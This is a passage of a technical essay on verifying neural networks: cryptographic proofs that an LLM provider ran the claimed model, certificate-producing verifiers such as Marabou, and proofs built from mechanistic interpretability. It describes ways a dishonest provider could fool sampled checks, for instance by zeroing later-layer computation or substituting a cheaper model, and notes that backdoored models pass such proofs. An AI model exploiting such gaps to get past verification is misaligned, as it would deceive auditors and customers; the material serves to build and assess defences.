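The mismatch disappears if the company runs the integer model for its customers. Solberg wrote a proof system, Sable, and software that serves exactly the integer function that Sable proves. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. If the model samples tokens at random, the proof also shows that the seed was derived from a number the customer supplied. FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete.

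Sable is fast partly because it calculates modulo a prime small enough for each number to fit in one 32-bit machine word. The small prime creates a risk that numbers wrap, so that an equation holds modulo the prime but fails for ordinary whole numbers. The largest sums in a transformer come close to Solberg's prime, so every constraint has to include bounds that prevent its numbers from wrapping. Solberg tested one of these bounds with a forged proof that used a wrapped number. The verifier rejected the proof, but accepted it once the bound was removed.

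Solberg measured Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32.5 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU:

| Tokens in the proof | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time, one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| 16,384 in four texts | 253 s | 251 MB | 27 s |
| 16,384 in one text | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s |

Proving one long text costs more than proving four short ones because attention compares each position with all earlier ones. At public rental prices, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Producing it takes 50 times as long as running the integer model and about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version of the same network.

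That is close to FlashProve's overhead, although the two systems use different primes, commitments and models. Both are also much faster than zkLLM, which took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths (counting only active parameters), and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on this model. Faster GPUs account for part of the improvement.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so for now the system is suitable only when the weights are already public or the auditor is allowed to see them.

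The integer model is also slightly worse than the original. Its perplexity on encyclopedia text is 8.3% higher, compared with 0.7% higher for a standard 8-bit floating-point version. The integer model's top choice of next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. The loss on practical tests is smaller. It answered 81.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% of school mathematics problems, against 88.6%.

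Solberg traced about a third of the perplexity gap to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compute its scores. Using 12 bits would remove that third of the gap, but the larger scores would no longer fit the lookup table for exponentials. An extra rounding step would fix this but increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

The integer model is also slower to serve. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's software generates tokens at 79% of the rate of the 8-bit floating-point version and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. These slowdowns seem tolerable for a customer who needs proof of a particular reply, but a company would be less willing to accept them for all its traffic if only a few customers ask for proofs.

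Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026, may have reached similar speeds. Infobae reports that the company claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but has not published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable ran its benchmarks on a single H100 and describes them as alpha results. Its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens and also rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers.

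### Changing what the proof has to cover

The protocol that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 avoids much of this work by starting from a transformer designed to be easy to prove. It replaces softmax with a polynomial and leaves some corrections unproved. Its guarantee also requires a second computer that doesn't collude with the prover. FlashProve and Sable start from existing weights and prove the nonlinear steps with tables, so they don't need a second computer and are better suited to models that companies have already trained.

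Song keeps the original floating-point model and checks only a sample of its computation. The provider records and commits to the intermediate values of a run, and random challenges select the blocks to check. Each check recomputes one operation from the recorded inputs and accepts any result within that operation's rounding tolerance. Because every check starts from values the hardware produced, rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

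If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, then $k$ random samples all miss it with probability

$$(1 - \sigma)^k.$$

With $\sigma = 1/2$ and 105 samples, this probability is $2^{-105}$. A cheat who generated $2^{64}$ different proofs, hoping that one would pass, would succeed with probability about $2^{-41}$. The weakness is the threshold, which lets a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still be able to pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

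The checks can also greatly understate some kinds of cheating. In an 80-layer model, a provider could set everything the network computes about the prompt to zero after layer 6. This would save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, but the checks might count only about 4% of the computation as wrong, because the later calculations would be consistent with those zeros. Song excludes this attack as too exotic because nobody would compute this way except to deceive the checker. But soundness is supposed to hold against deliberate deception, so the guarantee is considerably weaker than FlashProve's.

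The measured savings are not yet convincing. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller than the one Solberg used, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Verifying it takes only about 10 milliseconds. No one has yet proved that this version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives up more certainty for a much larger gain in speed. The provider commits to the trace, and the checker follows random paths through it from the output back towards the input. In the twelve-clause network, where a cheat had falsified $h_2$ and $y$, a path would start at $y$, continue to $h_1$ or $h_2$, and find the error half the time.

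In a large network, checking a random path would almost always miss a single false step. The method therefore relies on a substituted model producing a trace that differs from the right one in many places, and tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier supported this assumption. Proving takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for full proofs. The method suits an auditor who can repeat the check. If each check exposed a substitution only 1% of the time, 500 checks would all miss it less than 1% of the time. The method gives little protection to a customer who cares about one particular reply.

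| System | Model and arithmetic | Proving time | Proof size and checking time | What a valid proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, integers | 0.3 s and 0.7 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s to check | The whole output is correct |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, integers | 9 s per 1,024-token window | 18.8 MB, 17 s | By default, one token is the top choice; the weights stay hidden |
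| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, integers | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB, 19 s | The whole reply is correct, including sampling and stopping |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, floating point with tolerances | 450 s per proof | 8 MB, about 10 ms | Errors probably stay below a threshold, by default half |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, sampled trace | Milliseconds | Somewhat larger than a full proof | Repeated checks will probably expose a substituted model |

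The proving times come from different hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

### Which model, and is it any good?

Ticong points out that customers must get the commitment to the weights from someone they trust. If it comes only from the company they are checking, the company can commit to a cheap model, call it the expensive one, and still give a valid proof for every reply.

If the commitment is trustworthy, the main benefit of these proofs may be to connect a service with earlier tests of its model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how an auditor could use such proofs to check whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators examined. Any assurance about safety would come from the evaluation, since a model that has a hidden backdoor or gives wrong medical advice can produce equally valid proofs. The proof also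 doesn't explain the answer, because the verifier checks the arithmetic but not what the numbers represent.

The evaluators would have to test the integer version, since rounding can change a model's behaviour in ways that an average score doesn't show. Solberg tested Qwen3-32B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The original model began 92 of its answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, while the integer version began 527 that way.

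## Measured sizes of proofs about trained networks

Testing a model on a finite list of inputs guarantees nothing about other inputs. A verifier can instead prove a universal claim, and a few also write out the proof so that a separate program can check it. Such proofs probably have to be enormous in the worst case, but researchers have measured their length for some small trained networks.

### A contradiction at every leaf

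Take a network with one input $x$ between −2 and 2 and two hidden nodes:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 3h_2.$$

The output rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then falls. Suppose we want to prove that it always stays below 1.25.

The quickest method relaxes each ReLU separately. If the sum $s$ inside a node lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and the relaxation allows the whole triangle that the bend spans:

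$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq s, \quad h \leq \frac{u}{u-l}(s - l).$$

These constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the largest $y$ they permit. The maximum is 1.5, at $x = 1$, $h_1 = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 0$. The real network can't produce these values, because ReLU(1) is 1. A relaxation permits every real violation, but it can also permit false ones, and here it fails to prove a true claim. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) lists a class of verifiers that stop at this point and calls their single list of multipliers a dual certificate.

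 Such a certificate is short, but no such certificate exists for our claim, because the relaxed constraints really do allow $y = 1.5$.

Other verifiers respond to a false alarm by splitting the problem into cases, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes. Here one split is enough. Either the first node is inactive and $h_1 = 0$, or it is active and $h_1 = x$. In each case we assume that $y \geq 1.25$ and look for a contradiction. The active case contains these three inequalities:

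| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $x - 3h_2 \geq 1.25$ | the assumption about $y$ | 1 |
| $h_2 - x \geq -1$ | $h_2$ is at least $x - 1$ | 1 |
| $h_2 \geq 0$ | ReLU is never negative | 2 |

Scaling each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels both variables and leaves $0 \geq 0.25$. In the inactive case, the assumption becomes $-3h_2 \geq 1.25$, and adding three times $h_2 \geq 0$ gives $0 \geq 1.25$. The proof consists of one split and five multipliers.

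A list of multipliers like this is a Farkas certificate. Farkas's lemma guarantees that one exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If we write the inequalities as $Av \leq b$, the certificate is a list $\lambda$ of non-negative numbers with

$$\lambda^\top A = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda^\top b < 0.$$

The verifier may have to work hard to find $\lambda$, but the checker only multiplies and adds.

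For a larger network, the proof is a tree. Each branching point splits on one network node, and each leaf has a Farkas certificate for its case. Each level of splits can double the number of leaves, so a network with 300 undecided nodes could need up to $2^{300}$ leaves, or about $10^{90}$.

Verifiers avoid many splits by first deriving tighter bounds. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives the example of a node whose sum is $s = -2x - 1/5$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying $-x \leq 0$ by 2 and adding the result to $s + 2x \leq -1/5$ gives $s \leq -1/5$, so the node is always inactive and needs no split. A proof can include this bound as a lemma, with the multipliers 2 and 1 as its certificate.

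### Proofs for a collision-avoidance system

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits, to produce proofs of this kind. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could produce a proof when it found no violation.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes. Checking four properties per network gave 180 queries, and Marabou reported that no violation existed in 113 of them. The proofs for those 113 had over 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof. A full binary tree with 14 levels of splits has about that many leaves, while one that split on all 300 ReLUs would have $2^{300}$.

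Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it. The check failed at 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the queries, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou's floating-point arithmetic. Isac, Barrett and colleagues passed those leaves to cvc5, a general solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that Marabou's conclusions were correct despite the faulty proofs, taking under 20 seconds for each leaf.

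The 5.7% figure may understate the overhead of producing proofs, because the researchers turned off the parts of Marabou that didn't yet support proof production. Marabou also simplifies each query before the proof begins, and the proof doesn't cover that step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features two years later.

### Making the proofs smaller

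Memory was a bigger problem than time. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of Marabou on the same 45 networks, again with four properties each, and with a 16 GB memory limit. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries. Much of the proof consisted of lemmas that Marabou stored as soon as it derived them, whether or not it used them later.

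Their method removes lemmas in two stages:

1. Starting from the contradiction at a leaf, it finds the lemmas that the contradiction uses, then the lemmas that those use, and so on. It discards the rest.
2. It looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. The active case above ended in $0 \geq 0.25$. If a lemma had contributed only 0.1 to the right-hand side, the proof could use the original, weaker bound instead and would still reach the contradiction $0 \geq 0.15$.

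The table shows the results for the version they considered best. A proof's size is the number of lists of multipliers in it, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Network | Average size before | Average size after | Change in checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 layers of 50 nodes | 302,021 | 53,145 | −88% |
| Control systems | 65 to 198 nodes | 163,592 | 51,493 | −80% |
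| Handwritten digits | 7 layers of 250 nodes | 49,202 | 11,550 | −78% |
| Wine types | 112 nodes of three kinds | 55,343 | 34,847 | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 2 layers of 16 nodes | 25,550 | 8,027 | −66% |
| Sentences | 1 layer of 128 nodes | 55,067 | 10,063 | −84% |

On most benchmarks, the minimisation added 7% to 20% to the running time. The first stage alone removed most of the unnecessary lemmas. On ACAS Xu it also eliminated all 57 memory failures, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit. The number of completed queries rose from 123 to 151.

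These averages cover only the queries that every version of the method completed, so they leave out the ones that ran out of memory and probably had the longest proofs. This also helps explain why the digit classifier, by far the largest network, has fairly short proofs. Without minimisation, Marabou reached the time limit on 81 of its 189 queries.

Network size is a poor guide to proof size. The robot controller has only 32 hidden nodes, but its original proofs were about half as long as those for the digit classifier, which has 1,750 hidden nodes. The difficulty of a proof also depends on the claim. Each query about the digit classifier concerned small changes to one image and one possible wrong answer, so even a complete set of proofs would cover only small changes to 21 images.

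Each list of multipliers can also be long. For ACAS Xu, Marabou uses about two equations per node and one multiplier per equation, so each list has roughly 600 multipliers. Before minimisation, an average proof could therefore contain up to 180 million numbers, for a network with about 13,000 weights. Many multipliers may be zero, which would make the stored proof smaller.

Gokavarapu proves that a Farkas certificate never needs more than $d + 1$ non-zero multipliers for a problem with $d$ variables, however many inequalities there are. For instance, $z_1 \leq 1/8$, $z_2 \leq 1/8$ and $z_1 + z_2 \geq 1/3$ contradict each other, and the certificate uses all three, one more than the number of variables. This limit helps most when a verifier has added many extra inequalities. For ACAS Xu, the limit is also about 600, so it wouldn't guarantee much shorter lists than Marabou already has.

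The theorem limits the size of each leaf but not the number of leaves. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a way to reuse work between leaves. If both sides of a split have certificates for a bound, the checker can combine them into a lemma that holds before the split, and the verifier can then use that lemma elsewhere. It is unclear how much this would shorten real proofs, because the paper has no benchmarks and its worked examples have only one or two ReLU nodes.

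### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain the same kinds of errors as the verifier. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that it never accepts a proof of a false claim.

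The soundness proof is by induction from the leaves of the tree to its root. At a leaf, Farkas's lemma shows that the inequalities have no solution. At a split, any violation in the problem being split would also occur in at least one of the two cases, so if neither case contains a violation, the problem doesn't either.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLU nodes and a robot controller with 32. It accepted all 456 proofs they gave it, as did the original checker. The average times were very different:

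| Network | Finding the proof | Original checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking a proof with Imandra takes more than four times as long as finding it, so the certificate reduces how much the user has to trust but doesn't save the user any work. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to exact arithmetic and part to simple data structures that they could replace with faster ones.

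The test also excluded 50 proofs of 5 MB or more, about a tenth of the total. It disabled lemmas that depend on the shape of ReLU, such as the rule that if a node's output is at most 5, the sum inside it is also at most 5. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues listed support for such lemmas as future work, so the formally verified checker couldn't yet handle the kind of proof their minimisation produces.

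Even a perfect checker would prove the claim only for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. The deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic and can behave differently, as Jia and Rinard's attack showed.

### Networks that are Boolean from the start

Binarized networks avoid this gap because all their nodes output 0 or 1. But translating even a few hundred nodes into clauses can produce millions of them. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead extended a Boolean solver, its proof format and its checker so that each node remains a single constraint.

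For example, suppose $x_4$ is 1 exactly when at least two of $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$ are true. If the solver already knows that $x_4 = 0$, then $x_1$ and $x_3$ can't both be 1, so it may add the clause $(\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_3)$. The proof records the new clause, the node and the fact about $x_4$. The checker confirms the step by counting, so it doesn't need a list of clauses for the node.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 960 queries about whether changing a few input bits could alter a network's answer. In 835 cases it could, and the altered input is itself the certificate. The other 125 needed proofs, and the choice of format made a large difference:

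| How the solver represents a node | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clauses | 77 | 77 |
| Inequalities over Boolean variables | 123 | 67 |
| One constraint per node | 125 | 124 |

The middle row shows that a solver can answer a question quickly but produce a proof that takes longer than the 500-second limit to check.

The new checker has a formal correctness proof down to its machine code. While developing the system, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver that made it draw incorrect conclusions from some nodes. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it.

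Most of the robustness claims were false, so the system estimates how many inputs violate them. It adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining violations. If $n$ violations are left after $m$ constraints, the estimate is $n \times 2^m$. The certificate lists these $n$ violations and proves that no others satisfy the constraints. With the experiment's settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with probability at least 80%. The system certified 86% of the counts, compared with 4% for the version that used ordinary clauses.

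Logic gate networks replace each node with a gate that has only two inputs. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two bits, and afterwards it keeps just one of them. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on five tabular datasets, including credit and census records. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, so the largest had 900 gates.

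One of the claims, about fairness, was that changing only a person's gender or ethnicity never alters the network's decision when the network is sufficiently confident in it. The formula contains two copies of the network and is satisfiable exactly when some pair of people violates the claim. Kresse and colleagues repeated the query to find the lowest confidence level at which no such pair exists. They also checked that some input reaches that level, because otherwise the claim would be true but apply to no input. In some of their robustness tests on the census data, no input reached the required level.

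These networks lost little or no accuracy compared with the conventional networks in earlier verification studies. On the census data, extra gates improved accuracy most when they were in the last layer. Networks with 300 gates in the last layer and 150 in each earlier layer reached about 83.4%, but took much longer to verify than networks with the extra gates in the earlier layers, which reached 82.6%. All the tests used tables with 7 to 16 columns, so they don't show how much accuracy such networks would lose on images or text.

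The solver completed the fairness searches for four of the five datasets within the eight-hour limit. On the fifth, the credit data, which had the most columns, the gender search finished for only one network with 150 gates per layer and for none of the larger networks. Kresse and colleagues report the solver's answers but no independently checked proofs, so their results show that the claims are feasible to decide but not how long a certificate would be.

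### Formula size and proof length

The digit classifier, with 1,750 hidden nodes and about 570,000 weights, is the largest network of known size in these proof experiments. Qwen2.5-32B, the language model whose individual runs Solberg proved, has about 57,000 times as many parameters. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues included every benchmark from the annual verification competition that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, so the digit classifier is probably close to that tool's limit.

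For ReLU networks, the main obstacle is the length of the proof. The formula has only a few equations per node, and its size is roughly proportional to the number of weights. The sentence classifier in the minimisation tests has just 4,096 weights, which take up 32 kilobytes at eight bytes each. Without minimisation, Marabou exhausted 2 GB of memory on 272 of the 1,080 queries about this classifier. The most effective version of minimisation reduced that number to 208.

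The credit networks give similar evidence. With 150 gates per layer, two copies contain 900 gates, which need at most 3,600 clauses. Comparing the outputs adds clauses, but the formula is still tiny by the standards of modern solvers, yet eight hours were usually not enough to solve it. Formula size matters more for binarized networks, where keeping each node as one constraint raised the number of certified answers from 77 to 124.

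A language model would make both problems worse. Even if a ReLU network with a million hidden nodes needed no more than 50,000 lists of multipliers, about as many as the sentence classifier, each list could have two million entries, because there are two equations per node. The proof could then take up 800 GB, which is large but possible to store. The main uncertainty is the number of lists, because each additional split can double it.

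Proofs about transformers also need a different kind of leaf. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, so fixing which ReLUs are active doesn't reduce the rest of the network to a linear program. A verifier would have to replace attention with linear bounds and prove them valid before it could use a Farkas certificate.

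## Proofs built from an explanation of the network's insides

Marabou treats a network as a list of equations and splits the problem into cases until each one is easy. For the short accuracy proof of the four-number network, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the network does its task, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability, and then used that explanation to skip most of the cases. If this works more widely, some universal claims could have practical certificates even though no general method exists.

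### From an explanation to a guarantee

A compact proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument, written once, that for any weights this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the record of the run is the certificate.

The program can also take the explanation as an input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) writes this program as $V(\theta, E)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $E$ is the explanation. The bound has to be valid even if $E$ is wrong, because otherwise anyone could submit the "explanation" that the network is always right. At worst, a wrong explanation weakens the bound.

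We can then judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to check the proof and how close the bound comes to the true accuracy. Without any explanation, a checker can guarantee 0% with no computation, about 50% by testing half the inputs, or the exact accuracy by testing all of them. An explanation is useful if it improves on these options. Gross told Filan in a podcast interview (*40*, 2025) that the computation counted doesn't include the time spent studying the network, so a compact proof is quick to check but may be very slow to find.

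### Fewer cases for the four-number network

Given a list such as 17, 52, 8, 31, the network combines three ingredients:

- Attention gives the number in position $i$ a positive weight $e^{a_i}$, which depends on that number and on the last number in the list.
- Each number has its own scores for the 64 possible answers, and the network averages these scores using the attention weights.
- The last number also adds some scores directly, without going through attention.

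Take a wrong answer, say 31. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which the scores of the number in position $i$ favour 31 over 52, and let $h$ be the amount that the direct scores add. The network prefers 31 to 52 exactly when

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{a_i} g_i}{\sum_i e^{a_i}} + h > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \sum_i e^{a_i}(g_i + h) > 0.$$

In the second sum, each number contributes one term. If we ignore the small effect of position, replacing the 8 with another 17 changes only the term for the 8. So the sum for 17, 52, 8, 31 is halfway between the sums for 17, 52, 17, 31 and 8, 52, 8, 31. If 31 loses to 52 on both of those lists, it also loses on the original.

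The program therefore needs to test only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the least favourable order for each list, which weakens the result only slightly because position hardly matters in these networks. For a longer list of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about $5 \times 10^{40}$ operations, whereas the number needed for the shorter proof grows as $v^3k^2$, which is about $10^8$.

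Proofs that need less computation look at two numbers at a time instead of all combinations of three. They assume the worst about the third number, which can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. For one number the parts are 5 and −5, and for another they are 0 and 0. The total is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −5, which no single number produces. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the guarantee for the third proof in the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

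| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with simplified attention and direct scores | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Simplified attention, with a cheaper bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

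The simplifications save nothing for such a small network, but some would matter for larger ones. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in total on the 151 networks and tested the approach on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths.

The results support the idea that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. Testing every input treats the network as about $2^{30}$ unexplained numbers, one for each possible answer to each list. Splitting it into parts leaves about $2^{14}$, mostly the entries of three 64 × 64 tables. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee also tended to be tighter when the explanation was more accurate, meaning that the network more closely matched the simplified picture of attention.

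### Structureless errors

In the simplified explanation, the attention a number receives depends only on its size. We can write the attention scores as a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. Under this explanation, all the rows are the same. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table, so the explanation leaves out very little.

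Proving that the remainder is harmless is surprisingly difficult. The network stores the table only as four smaller matrices, and multiplying them together is one of the computations that a shorter proof tries to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately and bounding what was left over. Since they didn't know how the leftovers combine, they had to assume the worst case. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy guarantee was useless.

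They call such leftovers structureless errors, and a rough calculation shows how much these errors can weaken a proof's bound. Each entry in a product of four matrices that are 32 numbers wide is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms. If the terms had random signs, most of them would cancel, as rounding errors do. A proof can't count on that, so its bound is typically about 181 times too pessimistic. With matrices 4,096 wide, the factor would be about 262,000.

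Computing with more bits of precision shrinks rounding errors but not structureless errors, which are part of what the network learned. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why structureless errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Gross described a harder version to Filan, where the noise comes from parts of the network that do something important elsewhere, so nobody can simply remove it. For instance, networks may store features as directions that are almost at right angles. Random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly always have this property, but the obvious way to prove it for 10,000 particular directions is to check almost 50 million pairs. Gross suggested retraining networks to suppress useless noise and arranging the directions systematically instead of at random. As of March 2025, he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger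 proofs.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

Later work applied the method to networks with ordinary ReLU nodes. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, like two successive moves in the cup problem. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

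According to their explanation, the score for a possible answer $z$ depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is what remains of $z$ after undoing the two given rearrangements $x$ and $y$. For the correct answer, nothing remains. All 14,400 pairs are then versions of one problem, and a single forward pass settles them all. Real networks follow this pattern only approximately, so the verifier works in four steps:

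1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. It computes the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised network.
3. For each pair, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guaranteed accuracy was only 50.4%, because it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest.

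Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not work as the explanation described. Among the 55 networks with no visible departure from the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Its supporters had tested it by altering parts of a network and watching the effect, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from those tests on a network for which the explanation could not be true. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation than those tests are. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be partly right and its translation into a proof may be wasteful.

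### Addition as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the 512 ReLU nodes and what comes out, but had checked the step in between by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the nodes approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

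Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each node acts as one rectangle in the usual approximation of the area under the curve.

This allows a proof without running the nodes on any input. The curve's slope has a known bound, so each rectangle's position and width bound its error for all $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. Adding up these error bounds takes one step per node.

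The bound is valid but loose. In the main network, the true error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the proved bounds were between 48% and 70%. A bound of 100% or more would have been useless. Yip and colleagues could see that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but they had no computationally efficient way to prove how much. They also checked 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, every node's input and output frequencies matched as the explanation requires.

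### Attempts on language models

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activations in all layers of a model with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A proof can start from the answer that the features predict and then bound how far the real model may differ from it. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error after layer $l$, then

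$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $t_l$ is the new error from using the features to predict that layer. This has the same form as the bound for rounding errors, and it grows in the same way.

Much of $t_l$ arises because several features affect the same ReLU node. If one feature dominated each node, the proof could treat the features separately. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total influence on a node, on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations, and to 80% with about 20% more error. The bounds were useful for single blocks of ReLU nodes, but not for the whole model. Even a successful proof would cover only the model's performance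 on a given dataset.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to prove smaller claims about a model the size of GPT-2. Somani looked for the circuits, or small parts of the model, responsible for choosing the right closing bracket or quotation mark. For brackets, the extracted circuit matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads, so it simplified nothing. For quotation marks, Somani replaced attention heads with short programs and got a circuit with three connections that a solver could verify. The quotation-mark result is a proof about a rebuilt model, and it suggests that designing networks to be provable may be easier than explaining existing ones.

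Other recent guarantees are similarly limited:

- *BlockCert* (2025) uses a theorem checked in Lean to add up errors across a language model's blocks. The errors come from measurements on sample text, and the theorem needs an assumption about how much each block can magnify them, so the result doesn't cover all inputs.
- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves near a given input. Its tests with several layers used a synthetic transformer with at most four.
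- *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a region of inputs.

In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) noted that both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still worked only on small models.

### How hard it is to find the explanation

Compact proofs don't account for the computation required to find the explanation they need. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this computation for networks of ordinary nodes, which are also a component of transformers. They define a circuit as a subset of the nodes. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone, either for one input (local) or for every possible input (global).

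A proposed local circuit is easy to check because the checker only has to run it once, but finding a smallest one is NP-hard. Global problems can be harder still, because the circuit must work on every input. Deciding whether such a circuit exists has the same "some, then every" form as deciding whether a network has a backdoor, and several of the problems that Adolfi and colleagues study are $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. Many of the problems remain intractable when the network has few layers, and many have no efficient algorithm that reliably gets close to the best answer.

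More modest questions are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input. This kind of circuit is sufficient and contains at least one node, the breaking point, whose removal makes it fail. To find one, we can put the nodes in any order and remove them from the front. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so some single removal must break it. Binary search finds that removal in about 11 runs for the digit classifier with 1,750 hidden nodes.

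The circuit may still contain hundreds of useless nodes, and it may fail on a different input. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap between local and global questions helps explain why some circuits look faithful in experiments but turn out not to be.

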